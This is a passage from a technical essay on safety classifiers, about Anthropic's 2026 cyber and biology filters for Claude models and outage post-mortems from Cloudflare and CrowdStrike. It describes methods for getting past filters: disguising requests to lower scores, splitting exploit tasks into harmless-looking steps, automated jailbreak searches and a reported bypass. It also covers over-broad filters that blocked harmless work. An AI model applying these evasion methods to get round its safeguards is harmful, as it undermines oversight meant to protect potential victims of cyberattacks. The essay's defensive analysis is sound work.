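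Teams can often avoid leaving any group unprotected. They can keep the old filter running for the comparison group, or give both groups the new filter and vary only what happens after a flag, such as refusing requests from one group and answering the other with a weaker model. If they need an unprotected group, they should decide beforehand how large it has to be and when to restore its protection.

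## Testing on a weaker model first and launching strict: Anthropic's filters in 2026

Anthropic spent much of 2026 preparing filters for models that are unusually good at hacking and biology. It tried its new hacking filters on a weaker model, then released a stronger model with filters so broad that they blocked a lot of harmless work. It loosened those filters over the summer. Most of the published results come from Anthropic, but customers, outside testers and policy researchers supplied some evidence.

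### A trial on Claude Opus 4.7

In early April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organizations that defend or maintain critical software. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities that Anthropic wanted stronger filters before offering anything like it to the public. A week later the company released a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, to everyone, with new filters that block prohibited and high-risk cybersecurity requests. Anthropic presented this as a trial and said that lessons from real use would help it release Mythos-class models more widely.

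A silent run spares users a filter's false positives while the developer learns how well the filter works. Testing on a weaker model instead reduces the harm from false negatives. The filter misses the same number of attack requests on either model, but attackers get less help from the weaker one. Anthropic had also experimented with limiting Opus 4.7's hacking abilities during training.

Opus 4.7 could still do considerable harm. It scored 73.1% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, compared with 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 66.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to the blogger jcmunera. An attacker without access to Mythos Preview therefore had good reason to try Opus 4.7, which made the trial riskier but probably also more informative.

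The filters blocked requests from the start, so the filters' mistakes affected users. Helton describes such a refusal from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. The error message suggested switching to an older model or applying to the Cyber Verification Program, which loosens the filters for security professionals. Anthropic approved Helton for dual-use work a few days after the application. Users can't apply through the program to unlock work such as writing ransomware, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*.

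### Fable 5 launches behind broad filters

On 9 June, about eight weeks after the trial began, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. They are the same model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a public release.

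Fable 5's filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Flagged requests in these areas fell back to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. (Another set of safeguards, for research on AI models, was hidden from users until complaints led Anthropic to make it visible, as Fortune (2026) reported.)

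The fallback made it easier to accept a broad filter. When a request triggers the filter, Opus 4.8 answers it, whereas Opus 4.7's filter had blocked such requests outright. A programmer with a harmless question still gets an answer from a good model, and an attacker gets only what Opus 4.8 would have provided anyway. This protection depends on the filter recognizing the attack. In Anthropic's launch tests, the filters stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, but those tests did not include attempts to get past the filters.

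Anthropic reported that an outside bounty program found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. By the rule of three, that result is still compatible with attackers finding one about every 330 hours. After a public launch, users quickly reach that many hours, although most are less skilled than bounty hunters. Another outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 published jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them.

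The UK's AI Security Institute had more success. Anthropic's launch announcement said the institute had made "progress towards" a universal jailbreak in a brief test. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a more worrying account based on Anthropic's technical report on the model. According to CNAS, the institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

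### How the safety margin works

Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger safety margin than any of its earlier models. The scores below are invented, but they show how lowering the threshold creates this margin of blocked but probably harmless requests:

| Request | Score when asked plainly | Score when disguised | Result at a threshold of 0.7 | Result at a threshold of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write ransomware | 0.95 | 0.60 | Blocked only when plain | Blocked either way |
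| Develop an exploit for a known flaw | 0.80 | 0.45 | Blocked only when plain | Blocked either way |
| List a company's public servers | 0.50 | | Allowed | Blocked |
| Debug a crash in a network program | 0.42 | | Allowed | Blocked |
| Debug a spreadsheet formula | 0.05 | | Allowed | Allowed |

At 0.7, the filter blocks both dangerous requests when the user asks plainly, but misses them when they are disguised. At 0.4, it blocks the disguised versions too, but it also blocks two requests in the safety margin, one from someone listing public servers and one from someone fixing a crash.

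The margin also affects what an attacker gains from a successful jailbreak. Suppose an attacker finds a trick that lowers any score by 0.1. At the lower threshold, the trick gets the network program debugged, since 0.42 becomes 0.32, but it doesn't produce ransomware or an exploit. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, because it unlocks only work that the company considered probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behavior, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them.

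A wide margin is less useful against an attacker who can make a dangerous request look completely ordinary. If a disguise lowers a ransomware request's score to 0.05, any threshold low enough to block it would also block requests for spreadsheet help. A wide margin also helps less when someone splits a dangerous project into steps that are each harmless on their own.

In July, Anthropic explained how Fable 5's filters should treat four categories of cybersecurity request. They should block prohibited uses, such as malware and sabotage of power stations, and high-risk dual-use work, such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). They should allow many low-risk dual-use requests, but in practice they block a large fraction of these as part of the margin. They should allow benign work, such as debugging and reading security logs, and any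 blocks there are false positives.

The filter is working as intended when it blocks a penetration tester's request, though the block probably feels like a false positive to the tester. Making the filter more accurate wouldn't help the tester, who needs Anthropic to change its policy or verify who is asking. A team that counts complaints about its filter should therefore separate complaints about mistakes from complaints about the policy.

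### Why nearly all of biology was in the margin

Anthropic was much stricter about biology and launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Its tests suggested that the model could give a malicious expert significant help that was unavailable elsewhere. Harmless research can also look like dangerous research. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

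Anthropic argues that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for "weeks or months" while it refined the filter. This is a convincing argument that a broad filter was better than a delay for most users. A biologist would have used an Opus model for biology in the meantime under either plan, but the strict launch let the biologist use Fable 5 for other work and gave programmers and lawyers access at once. The filter wrongly blocked many requests, but few of those users were worse off than if the model had not existed.

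The argument is weaker for people who might be harmed by misuse. A delay would have kept Fable 5 away from attackers for those weeks, whereas a strict launch let them start trying to get past its filter immediately. The choice therefore depended mainly on how well the filter withstood attack, which the number of blocked biologists doesn't measure.

Anthropic narrowed the biology filter on 7 August, 59 days after launch. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 of those days, so launching with a strict filter gave the public about 40 more days of use than delaying the launch until August would have.

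### A bypass, a suspension and a stricter filter

Soon after launch, US officials learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

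Accounts of what led to the order differ. Anthropic describes nothing between the Amazon report and the government's decision. CNAS writes that researchers at several other companies had also found bypasses, and that the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. According to CNAS, the order was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict an AI model.

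The severity was also disputed. Government officials pointed to a "highly credible trusted partner" who had reported the jailbreak. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities and that all of them, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, attackers could already do these things without the jailbreak.

The security expert Katie Moussouris reached a similar conclusion after reading the government's report. She describes the behavior as ordinary defensive work in an Atlantic article by Matteo Wong (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic did not pay for this opinion, but chose whom to show the report to. CNAS still described the severity as contested on 26 June.

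Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a retrained filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one technique, and Anthropic did not say how many trials it ran. Even a 1% success rate could matter if an attacker can retry, since 100 independent attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic responds that the few responses that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need.

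The new filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and by Anthropic's own account, the technique it was meant to stop revealed no special hacking ability. Accepting more false alarms may have been sensible to end a suspension that affected every user, but it's hard to justify as a way of preventing cyberattacks. A developer that widens its margin under outside pressure should record why, because otherwise nobody will know later whether narrowing it again is safe.

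Anthropic also had no option between leaving the model running and turning it off for everyone. CNAS lists several such options that developers could prepare, such as patching the filter or limiting access to people with verified identities. None was certain to satisfy this order, but an identity check built before launch might have kept the model available to Americans.

The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the filters from before and after the suspension. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both were extremely strong. The center's test is more independent than a company's own, but the public has only Anthropic's summary of it.

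### Loosening the filters over the summer

By July, users were complaining that Fable 5's safeguards were too strict for coding, security work, biology and AI development, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic responded in three steps, the first of which again involved a weaker model:

| Date | Change | Published reduction | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | Opus 5 launches with less restrictive filters than Fable 5 | About 85%, expected | Interventions on Opus 5, compared with Fable 5 |
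| 7 August | Fable 5's biology filter allows more health and educational questions | About 85% | Biology fallbacks in Anthropic's tests |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 launches with more precise cyber filters and a looser policy | About 60%, on average | Cyber interventions per Claude Code session |

The 85% figure that SecurityWeek reported for Opus 5 compares two models, while the August 85% figure compares an old and a new filter on Fable 5.

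#### The biology filter

To narrow the biology filter, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what it should block and described harmless uses in detail. It asked internal and external experts to comment, made new training data from the revised rules, retrained the filter, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. Users could then ask Fable 5 about lab results or symptoms with far fewer fallbacks to a weaker model. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists gained much less than patients and students.

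In August, Anthropic described the 85% as a fall in biology-related fallbacks across its products. In September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* applied the figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. These may not be the same reduction, and a biologist would need to know which one applies. If the old filter caused 100 fallbacks, 80 on elementary questions and 20 on professional research, an 85% fall in the first group alone would leave 12 + 20 = 32 fallbacks, a total reduction of 68%.

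#### The cyber filter

The 60% figure also combines two changes. Fable 5.1 became more precise, and Anthropic began allowing it to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form of a program. Suppose 30 of every 100 earlier interventions were for this kind of work. Allowing that work would cut interventions to 70, and the filter would need to avoid another 30, or 43% of the remainder, to reach 40. Anthropic doesn't give the real split, so readers can't tell from the 60% figure how much the filter itself improved.

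The size of the reduction also depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares the new filters with Fable 5's "previous safeguards", which the July retraining had made stricter for routine coding. If that retraining raised interventions from, for example, 100 to 125, and the September figure uses the July filter as its baseline, a 60% reduction would leave 50. The reduction since launch would then be 50%, which is still large.

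Anthropic had a good reason to change the policy as well as the filter. It wants to stop Fable from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and by late July the public could use Opus 5. Anthropic had allowed Opus 5 to search source code from its launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical report on Fable 5.1, compares the models with their cyber filters off. Mythos 5 and 5.1 stand in for Fable 5 and 5.1, since they are the same underlying models:

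| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials on open-source software in which the model found a vulnerability | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| Trials in the same test in which it took full control of the program | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Working exploits for the Firefox browser in 250 trials | 131 | 221 | 245 |

Opus 5 found vulnerabilities about as often as the stronger models but was much worse at exploiting them. Once Opus 5 was public, blocking Fable from finding vulnerabilities in source code probably denied attackers very little, but blocking it from writing exploits still denied them some capability. Fable 5.1 is therefore now allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but it still hands over requests to write exploits, conduct penetration tests or look for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, whose source code attackers often lack.

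The right policy for a filter can therefore change even when the filter and its users stay the same. A request that would have given an attacker a rare ability in April may give the same attacker nothing new in September. Teams should review their margins when competing models appear, as well as when users complain.

### Did loosening make Fable easier to attack?

A filter that blocks fewer requests could also be missing more harmful ones. Anthropic tested for this with an automated attacker that can send a model up to 400 messages and go back to try another approach when a filter blocks it. Fable 5.1 withstood these attacks about as well as Fable 5. In another test, its filters caught nearly all known harmful examples. That test is now too easy to detect a small loss of recall, because two filters that both score close to 100% may still differ on harder attacks.

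Anthropic also paid outside companies to attack the new filters. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on tasks that each required reproducing an exploit for a known vulnerability. It sent more than 6,500 requests and found no universal jailbreak. It reported 11 possible breaks, one of which Anthropic dismissed because the policy allows finding and fixing a flaw.

In the other ten attempts, the testers split the task into requests that were each harmless or educational. Six produced no working exploit. The remaining four produced one only with help from a weaker model, which supplied or assembled the most dangerous part. Anthropic expects weaker models could do as well alone, though it doesn't report testing this.

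Changing the filter's threshold would not fix this weakness, because the policy allows each request. A filter would have to connect the requests across conversations, or Anthropic would have to block the ordinary work they resemble. The attacks in these tests took a lot of manual effort and worked only on particular tasks, so they are weak evidence of danger today. They do show how misuse can succeed even when a filter has a low false positive rate and high recall on single exchanges.

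The testing company Gray Swan used an automated attacker to try to get answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. The attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. By the rule of three, a success rate of up to about 3% is compatible with no successes in 100 questions, so this result can't rule out a small weakening since June. Another company, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.

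All these outside results come from companies under contract to Anthropic, and Anthropic published the summaries. They are still much better evidence than a fall in user complaints, which would happen whether the filter had become more precise or had stopped working.

### What an average of 5% hides

At launch, Fable 5's filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's early data. If flags were independent, a 5% session rate would mean that about 0.1% of requests were flagged in sessions of 50 requests, or about 0.5% in sessions of 10.

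Like an average flag rate, this figure can be low even when the filter is far worse for one group of users. If biologists accounted for 2% of sessions, and every one of their sessions triggered a fallback while only 2% of other users' sessions did, the overall rate would still be about 4%.

The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* relays a report from Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, that nearly all his Claude Code sessions fell back to Opus 4.8 on the first message, including one in which that message was just "hello!". One report can't show how common this was. If accurate, though, it suggests a fault, because even a filter meant to block nearly all biology shouldn't be triggered by a greeting.

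*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by deeplearning.ai, found that several independent organizations that test models couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. The share of prompts passed to Opus 4.8 varied widely between tests and reached 100% on ProgramBench. These rates show that someone with a specialized job may get the weaker model almost every time, but they don't predict what ordinary users will see, because benchmarks contain an unusual number of hard technical tasks.

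The safeguards also raised false alarms on office work. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Anthropic scored Fable 5 zero on every task where its safeguards intervened. Fable 5 scored 17.1% overall, while Opus 5, a cheaper and generally weaker model, scored 26.9%. Some of that gap may have other causes, and Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks the safeguards interrupted. A team preparing to launch with strict filters could first run this kind of test with the filters on and check the results for each occupation.

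Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios (2026), in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, that the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. This is one supplier's impression, but lost customers would not show up in the filter's own logs, since customers who leave stop producing flags.

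### What the weaker model could and couldn't teach

The April trial can be judged by what Anthropic learned from it about false positives and attackers. A weaker model is a reasonable substitute for studying false positives. People use Opus 4.7 much as they use Fable 5 to debug programs, read security logs and patch servers, so a filter that wrongly blocks this work on one model will probably block it on the other.

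Some evidence suggests that Anthropic used the traffic this way. When it tested Fable 5.1's filters, it sampled cyber-related sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but still more than Opus 5. Realistic harmless examples like these, taken from weaker models, are much more useful for measuring false positives than invented prompts. The result depends on how accurately the language model identified the defensive sessions.

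The sample may also be too favorable. Opus 4.7 had been blocking high-risk requests since April, and some security professionals may have stopped using it or moved to a less restricted version through the verification program, which would leave their work underrepresented in the traffic. Customers also give stronger models longer tasks, and a long session gives a filter more chances to make a mistake. Anthropic recommends Fable 5 for projects that run for days.

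Part of the filter also has to change with the model. Anthropic's cyber filter combines a probe with a separate language model, like the production system that Cunningham and colleagues tested. The language model reads text, so it can probably guard a new model with little change, but a new model needs a new probe because it represents the same text with different numbers. A trial on Opus 4.7 could improve the probe's training data, but Fable 5 still needed its own probe.

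#### Did the trial make Fable 5's filters more precise?

Fable 5 launched with stricter filters than Opus 4.7, and Anthropic itself called them stricter than ideal. That might suggest that the trial failed, but the number of false positives alone can't show this, because Anthropic chose a wider margin at the same time. An example with invented figures shows the difficulty:

| Filter | Recall | False positive rate |
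|---|---|---|
| Old filter, normal margin | 95% | 0.05% |
| Old filter, wide margin | 99% | 0.5% |
| Improved filter, wide margin | 99% | 0.2% |

The filter improves between the first row and the third, even though users see four times as many false alarms and conclude that it has got worse. The old filter would have caused ten times as many at the same recall. To find out whether a trial helped, a team has to compare the old and new filters at the same recall, on the same traffic. Anthropic's published figures for Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 don't allow this comparison, so it is unknown whether the trial made the June filters more precise.

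There is better evidence that the filters improved after launch. The September filters blocked less defensive work than the June ones and performed about as well against attacks. But by then Anthropic had also learned from Fable 5's traffic, which it had started keeping for 30 days, partly to find false positives. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from that traffic.

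#### Did it attract the attackers who matter?

Testing a filter on a weaker model shows less about how well it withstands attacks. Someone who wants to write ordinary malware might attack Opus 4.7's filter, since that model is useful enough for the job, but someone who needs the abilities of Mythos Preview would gain little by doing so. A skilled attacker who did get past the filter would also have a reason to keep the method secret until Anthropic used a similar filter on a stronger model.

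The events in June fit this worry. Anthropic had already run the filters on live traffic for eight weeks, but within days of launch it was dealing with a bypass found by Amazon's researchers. Fable 5 was a more valuable target than Opus 4.7, and it attracted people with the skill and motive to test it. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the same researchers might have found the bypass on Opus 4.7 had they looked, and the trial may have exposed other jailbreaks that Anthropic fixed before June.

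Paid testers can fill much of this gap, since they will attack whatever model they are hired to test. They have also become faster. CNAS describes an automated method, developed by the UK's AI Security Institute in February 2026, that improves an attack by observing only whether the system refuses. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. A developer would probably learn more about the strong model's resistance to expert attackers from a few days of such testing before release than from months of public use of a weaker model.

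A trial on a weaker model is therefore most useful for finding which users a filter will wrongly block and for catching faults in the notices, appeals and verification program around it. It is a poor way to estimate what share of expert attacks the filter will catch. Before relying on such a trial, a team should check that the weaker model is capable enough for some attackers to want to use it, and that its harmless traffic resembles what the stronger model will get.

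### Strict filters, verified users or a later release

OpenAI said in 2025 that it, too, often begins with stricter policies on a new model and adjusts them as it learns about the risks in production. It said this when it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that classifies content according to a written policy. This kind of filter reads the policy each time it makes a decision, so staff can loosen a rule by editing the text. Anthropic had to make new training data and retrain its biology filter, which took several weeks. Quick edits make a strict launch less disruptive because staff can correct its mistakes sooner, though they still need to test each edit against attacks.

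Both companies also vary the filter by user. The Context (2026) compares Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program with OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and describes a new industry habit of distrusting users until they are approved. Professionals who must apply before doing legitimate work can fairly complain about this, but when a request's danger depends on whether the user has permission, verification can provide information missing from the request itself.

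Anthropic expanded its verification programs as it loosened its filters. It set up a program for life scientists, with looser biology filters on Mythos 5.1. In October, it replaced the Cyber Verification Program's single level of access with three tiers. These programs make a strict public filter easier to defend if approval is quick and available to small organizations and people outside the United States. In September, though, only some US organizations could use Mythos 5.1.

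Another approach is to limit what users receive. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced ways for customers to get the model's defensive results, such as a patch or a security alert, without directing the model themselves. An attacker has much less opportunity to steer a service that only returns patches. This avoids much of the filter's hardest problem, guessing intentions from text, but it helps only with tasks that someone has turned into a product.

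In June, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin over a delay of weeks or months. In November, its chief executive argued for developing AI more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejects a halt to development but proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would limit the speed of AI progress. Required tests could delay a launch even if the company would rather launch with a strict filter.

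## When the safety component breaks the service

A filter can take down a service even if all its verdicts are correct. It uses processing power on every exchange, it can crash, and companies often update it through a fast channel that skips the staged release they use for other software. The best-documented examples come from network and computer security, where companies publish detailed post-mortems. These products look for hacking and automated traffic rather than filtering language-model conversations, but they also check live activity, and their owners face the same choice between updating quickly and updating carefully.

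| Outage | Change that set it off | Spread | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, 2 July 2019 | A firewall rule in log-only mode | Servers worldwide | 27 minutes |
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | A data file describing behaviour to look for | About 8.5 million Windows computers | 78 minutes to withdraw the file, much longer to repair the computers |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | A data file for a bot-detection model | Most of the company's core traffic | About 3 hours to the main repair |
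| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | Switching off a tool for testing firewall rules | 28% of web traffic on its network | 25 minutes |

### A silent rule that used up the processors

Cloudflare's firewall compares web requests with thousands of rules. On 2 July 2019, an engineer released a new rule to detect cross-site scripting, an attack that plants hostile code in a web page. The rule was meant to run in "simulate" mode, Cloudflare's version of shadow mode, so it couldn't block anyone. But the firewall still applied the rule to live requests. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) explains that the rule contained a badly written search pattern.

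Part of the pattern amounted to "any text, then any text, then an equals sign, then any text". The search software tries one way of dividing a request among these parts, and if that fails, it tries another. Graham-Cumming counts 23 steps to match "x=x", 33 with two x's after the equals sign, 45 with three and 555 with 20. These counts fit the formula n² + 7n + 15, where n is the number of those x's, so 1,000 of them would take about a million steps.

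The rule reached servers in more than 180 cities within seconds and used up the capacity of the processors that handle web traffic. Traffic fell by as much as 82%, according to Cloudflare's first account of the outage.

Before the release, automated tests sent the firewall a huge collection of requests to check that it blocked or allowed each one correctly, but they didn't measure processor use. A few weeks earlier, engineers had also mistakenly removed a safeguard against excessive processor use while reworking the firewall to use less processing power.

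The first alarm came after three minutes. By 14:02 UTC, 20 minutes into the outage, the engineers knew the firewall was responsible and wanted to turn it off worldwide. They couldn't log in to the control panel because the login system ran on the network that had failed. They had to use a bypass that few of them had practised. They turned the firewall off at 14:07, and traffic recovered within two minutes. Customers then had no firewall for 45 minutes, though Cloudflare's other protections kept working.

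Cloudflare restored the missing safeguard and inspected all 3,868 rules. It planned to add processor use to its tests, switch to search software with a guaranteed limit on running time, and release new rules in stages except during active attacks.

The outage means that a silent run on an AI service is safe only if a slow or broken filter can't delay or stop the live service, so the copied exchanges should go to separate machines. A team that runs the filter on the live route should set a time limit after which the service continues without the filter.

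Limiting a canary to 1% of accounts doesn't contain this kind of fault if all accounts share the same servers. On the invented service, 1% of traffic is about 1.2 exchanges a second. If each one tied up a processor core for ten minutes, about 700 cores would be busy at any moment, which could slow the service for everyone. The team should send the canary's traffic to separate servers. Cloudflare already did something similar with ordinary software, releasing it first to a data centre used only by employees.

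### Detection data that crashed Windows

CrowdStrike sells security software called the Falcon sensor, part of which runs in the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the sensor went to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. "Rapid Response Content", data files describing behaviour for the sensor to look for, had no staged rollout.

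On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released one of these files to gather information about possible new attack techniques. The format had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied values for only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that nobody had noticed because the tests and earlier releases used a wildcard in the last field, which matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. One of the new entries required a specific value in that field. The sensor tried to read the missing value from memory beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automated check for new entries did not catch the error because it also assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values.

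The company had relied partly on four earlier entries that had worked in live use. Four successes would be weak evidence even if they were a random sample, since they are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 53%. These four were weaker still, because none of them used the field that failed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this didn't repair computers that had already crashed and were stuck restarting. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports Microsoft's estimate that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1% of all Windows devices. They included computers at hospitals and airlines. Ten days after the release, about 99% of the sensors were online again.

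A rollback works only if the broken component can still receive it. Most AI filters run on the company's own servers, so they are easier to roll back than a filter inside an app on millions of phones. If CrowdStrike had first sent the faulty file to 1% of the computers that eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have failed, and CrowdStrike would probably have noticed within minutes.

CrowdStrike corrected the number of fields and made the sensor check how many values it has before reading one. The company now tests each field with specific values. It releases new entries to a canary group first and then to progressively larger groups, waiting at each stage to check for crashes, slowdowns and surges in false positives. Customers can also choose when and where to install them.

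### An oversized file for a bot-detection model

The outage of 18 November 2025 involved the component most like an AI safety filter. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each web request is to come from a bot, and website owners can block requests based on that score. The model depends on a file listing the traits, or "features", it considers. A database query rebuilds this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends each new version to its entire network. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software allowed at most 200.

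According to Cloudflare (2025), a change to database permissions made the query return duplicate rows, and the file exceeded the limit. Cloudflare was running two versions of the proxy, the program that passes traffic between visitors and websites. The newer version crashed, and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites with rules against bots would have blocked many real people.

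Engineers had written the query assuming it would list columns from only one database. The proxy also didn't check the file as strictly as it would check customer data, because the file came from Cloudflare itself. Engineers were introducing the permissions change gradually, but this didn't limit the damage because every file built with the new permissions went to the whole network.

The gradual change also made the fault harder to diagnose. The query sometimes ran on an updated part of the database and sometimes on a part that hadn't been updated yet, so the network kept failing and recovering. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, happened to fail as well.

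Customers began seeing errors at 11:28 UTC, and Cloudflare fixed the main problem at 14:30 by restoring an old file. The company later said the outage lasted about two hours and ten minutes, which doesn't match this timeline. Many customers couldn't log in to change their settings during the outage because the login page used a Cloudflare bot check that was also down. OpenAI's services were among those disrupted, according to International Business Times' *Cloudflare Down?* (2026).

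An AI safety filter depends on similar data, such as thresholds, lists of banned phrases or a written policy like the one gpt-oss-safeguard reads. Staff can change these without editing the code, and a bad change can do as much damage as a bug. Before loading a new file, the software should check that its size and values are plausible and that the filter still classifies a few known examples correctly. If any check fails, the service should keep using the old file.

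Cloudflare's fault produced scores of zero, which lead to a block on its scale. On most AI filters' scales, zero presumably means harmless, so the same fault would let everything through. An error in the filter should therefore produce a separate "no score" result, so that someone has to decide what the service does with it.

### An off switch that caused an outage

In early December 2025, Cloudflare was trying to protect its customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular library for building websites. To do this, its firewall needed to inspect larger requests, so engineers began gradually raising the size limit. An internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the new limit. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so the engineers switched it off through a channel that reaches every server within seconds.

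Cloudflare had used this off switch successfully in earlier incidents, but never on a rule that runs another set of rules (Cloudflare, 2025). The switch correctly skipped the rule, but the firewall then tried to read the results the rule would have produced and failed because they didn't exist. This bug had been in the code for years. It affected customers who used both the older proxy and Cloudflare's standard firewall rules.

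Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident after three minutes, and engineers reversed the change 22 minutes later. The company then blocked all changes to its network while it worked on better rollbacks. Its newer proxy, written in a programming language that prevents this kind of error, was unaffected.

Teams need to test off switches on every kind of rule the switches might have to disable, preferably on a few servers first. Staff also need a way to reach the switches that doesn't depend on the service they are repairing. For an AI service, the switch should normally restore the previous filter, because turning filtering off could leave users unprotected during the repair. The team should keep the previous version ready to load. In 2019, Cloudflare's rollback plan would have required building the complete firewall twice, which took too long for an emergency.

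### Why security companies update so quickly

Security companies have good reason to release updates quickly. After a software flaw becomes public, people often publish code showing how to exploit it, and attackers can use that code before website owners install a fix. Graham-Cumming cites a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint in May 2019, which attackers tried to exploit in large numbers soon after its announcement. Cloudflare's ordinary software releases could take days, and its firewall team was handling about eight rule changes a day. The company made a similar argument for its bot-detection file in 2025, saying that bot operators also change their tactics quickly.

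This argument doesn't justify the changes that caused these outages. Graham-Cumming describes the 2019 rule as a non-emergency change. CrowdStrike released its file as part of regular operations, to gather information. The 2025 outages began with a routine refresh of a data file and the removal of an internal tool. The companies had built fast channels for emergencies and then used them for routine work, including changes that may have seemed safe because they weren't meant to block anything.

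A short canary release can catch a sudden crash without much delay. Suppose the invented service sends each filter update to 1% of its servers for ten minutes before sending it everywhere. If one update in 1,000 would otherwise cause a 27-minute outage, and the canary always catches it, this saves about 186 exchanges per update on average. If the update would catch five more harmful exchanges a day, the ten-minute delay lets through about 0.035 of them, so the canary saves more than 5,000 exchanges for each extra harmful one it lets through.

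The figure falls to about 280 for a fix that stops 95 harmful exchanges a day. A team might reasonably skip the pause if attackers are already using a jailbreak to get help with weapons. But it should first require a named person to declare an emergency, so that skipping the pause doesn't become routine.

### What Cloudflare changed in 2026

After the 2019 outage, Cloudflare promised to release firewall rules in stages. Six years later, it was still sending some data files and settings to its entire network at once. In December 2025, it conceded in *Code Orange* (2025) that near-instant changes were "rarely necessary" and set out a plan to stage all changes to its settings and data. It aimed to finish most of the work by the end of March 2026.

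The repair work itself caused an outage on 20 February 2026. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an automated task that replaced a risky manual process for removing customers' internet addresses. The task was supposed to request only the addresses awaiting deletion, but it left a value blank, so the system returned every address that customers had brought to Cloudflare. An engineer stopped the task 50 minutes after the damage began, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 address blocks.

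It worked through the addresses one after another, so most customers were unaffected. Recovery still took more than six hours from the start of the outage, partly because Cloudflare's system for quickly restoring a saved copy of the settings wasn't ready. Staging limits how far a fault spreads, but a team also needs a fast way to undo the damage.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced on 1 May that the programme was complete. A new system called Snapstone packages changes to settings or data, releases them gradually and reverses them automatically if it detects a problem. Cloudflare also created backup ways to log in to 18 important internal services, and more than 200 staff practised using them in April.

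It's too early to say how well this works. In June, Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026) reported a 20-minute hardware failure in Dallas and a security-certificate fault that returned within a week. Exame's *O que é a Cloudflare?* (2026) reported connection errors around the world on 12 June but gave no cause. In September, the International Business Times article cited an outside tracker's count of 76 outages in 30 days, while Cloudflare said it had no significant disruption at the time.

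These counts mix small faults with large ones. The number of bad changes that Snapstone stopped before they spread would be better evidence, but Cloudflare's announcement doesn't include it.

### Letting traffic through or stopping it

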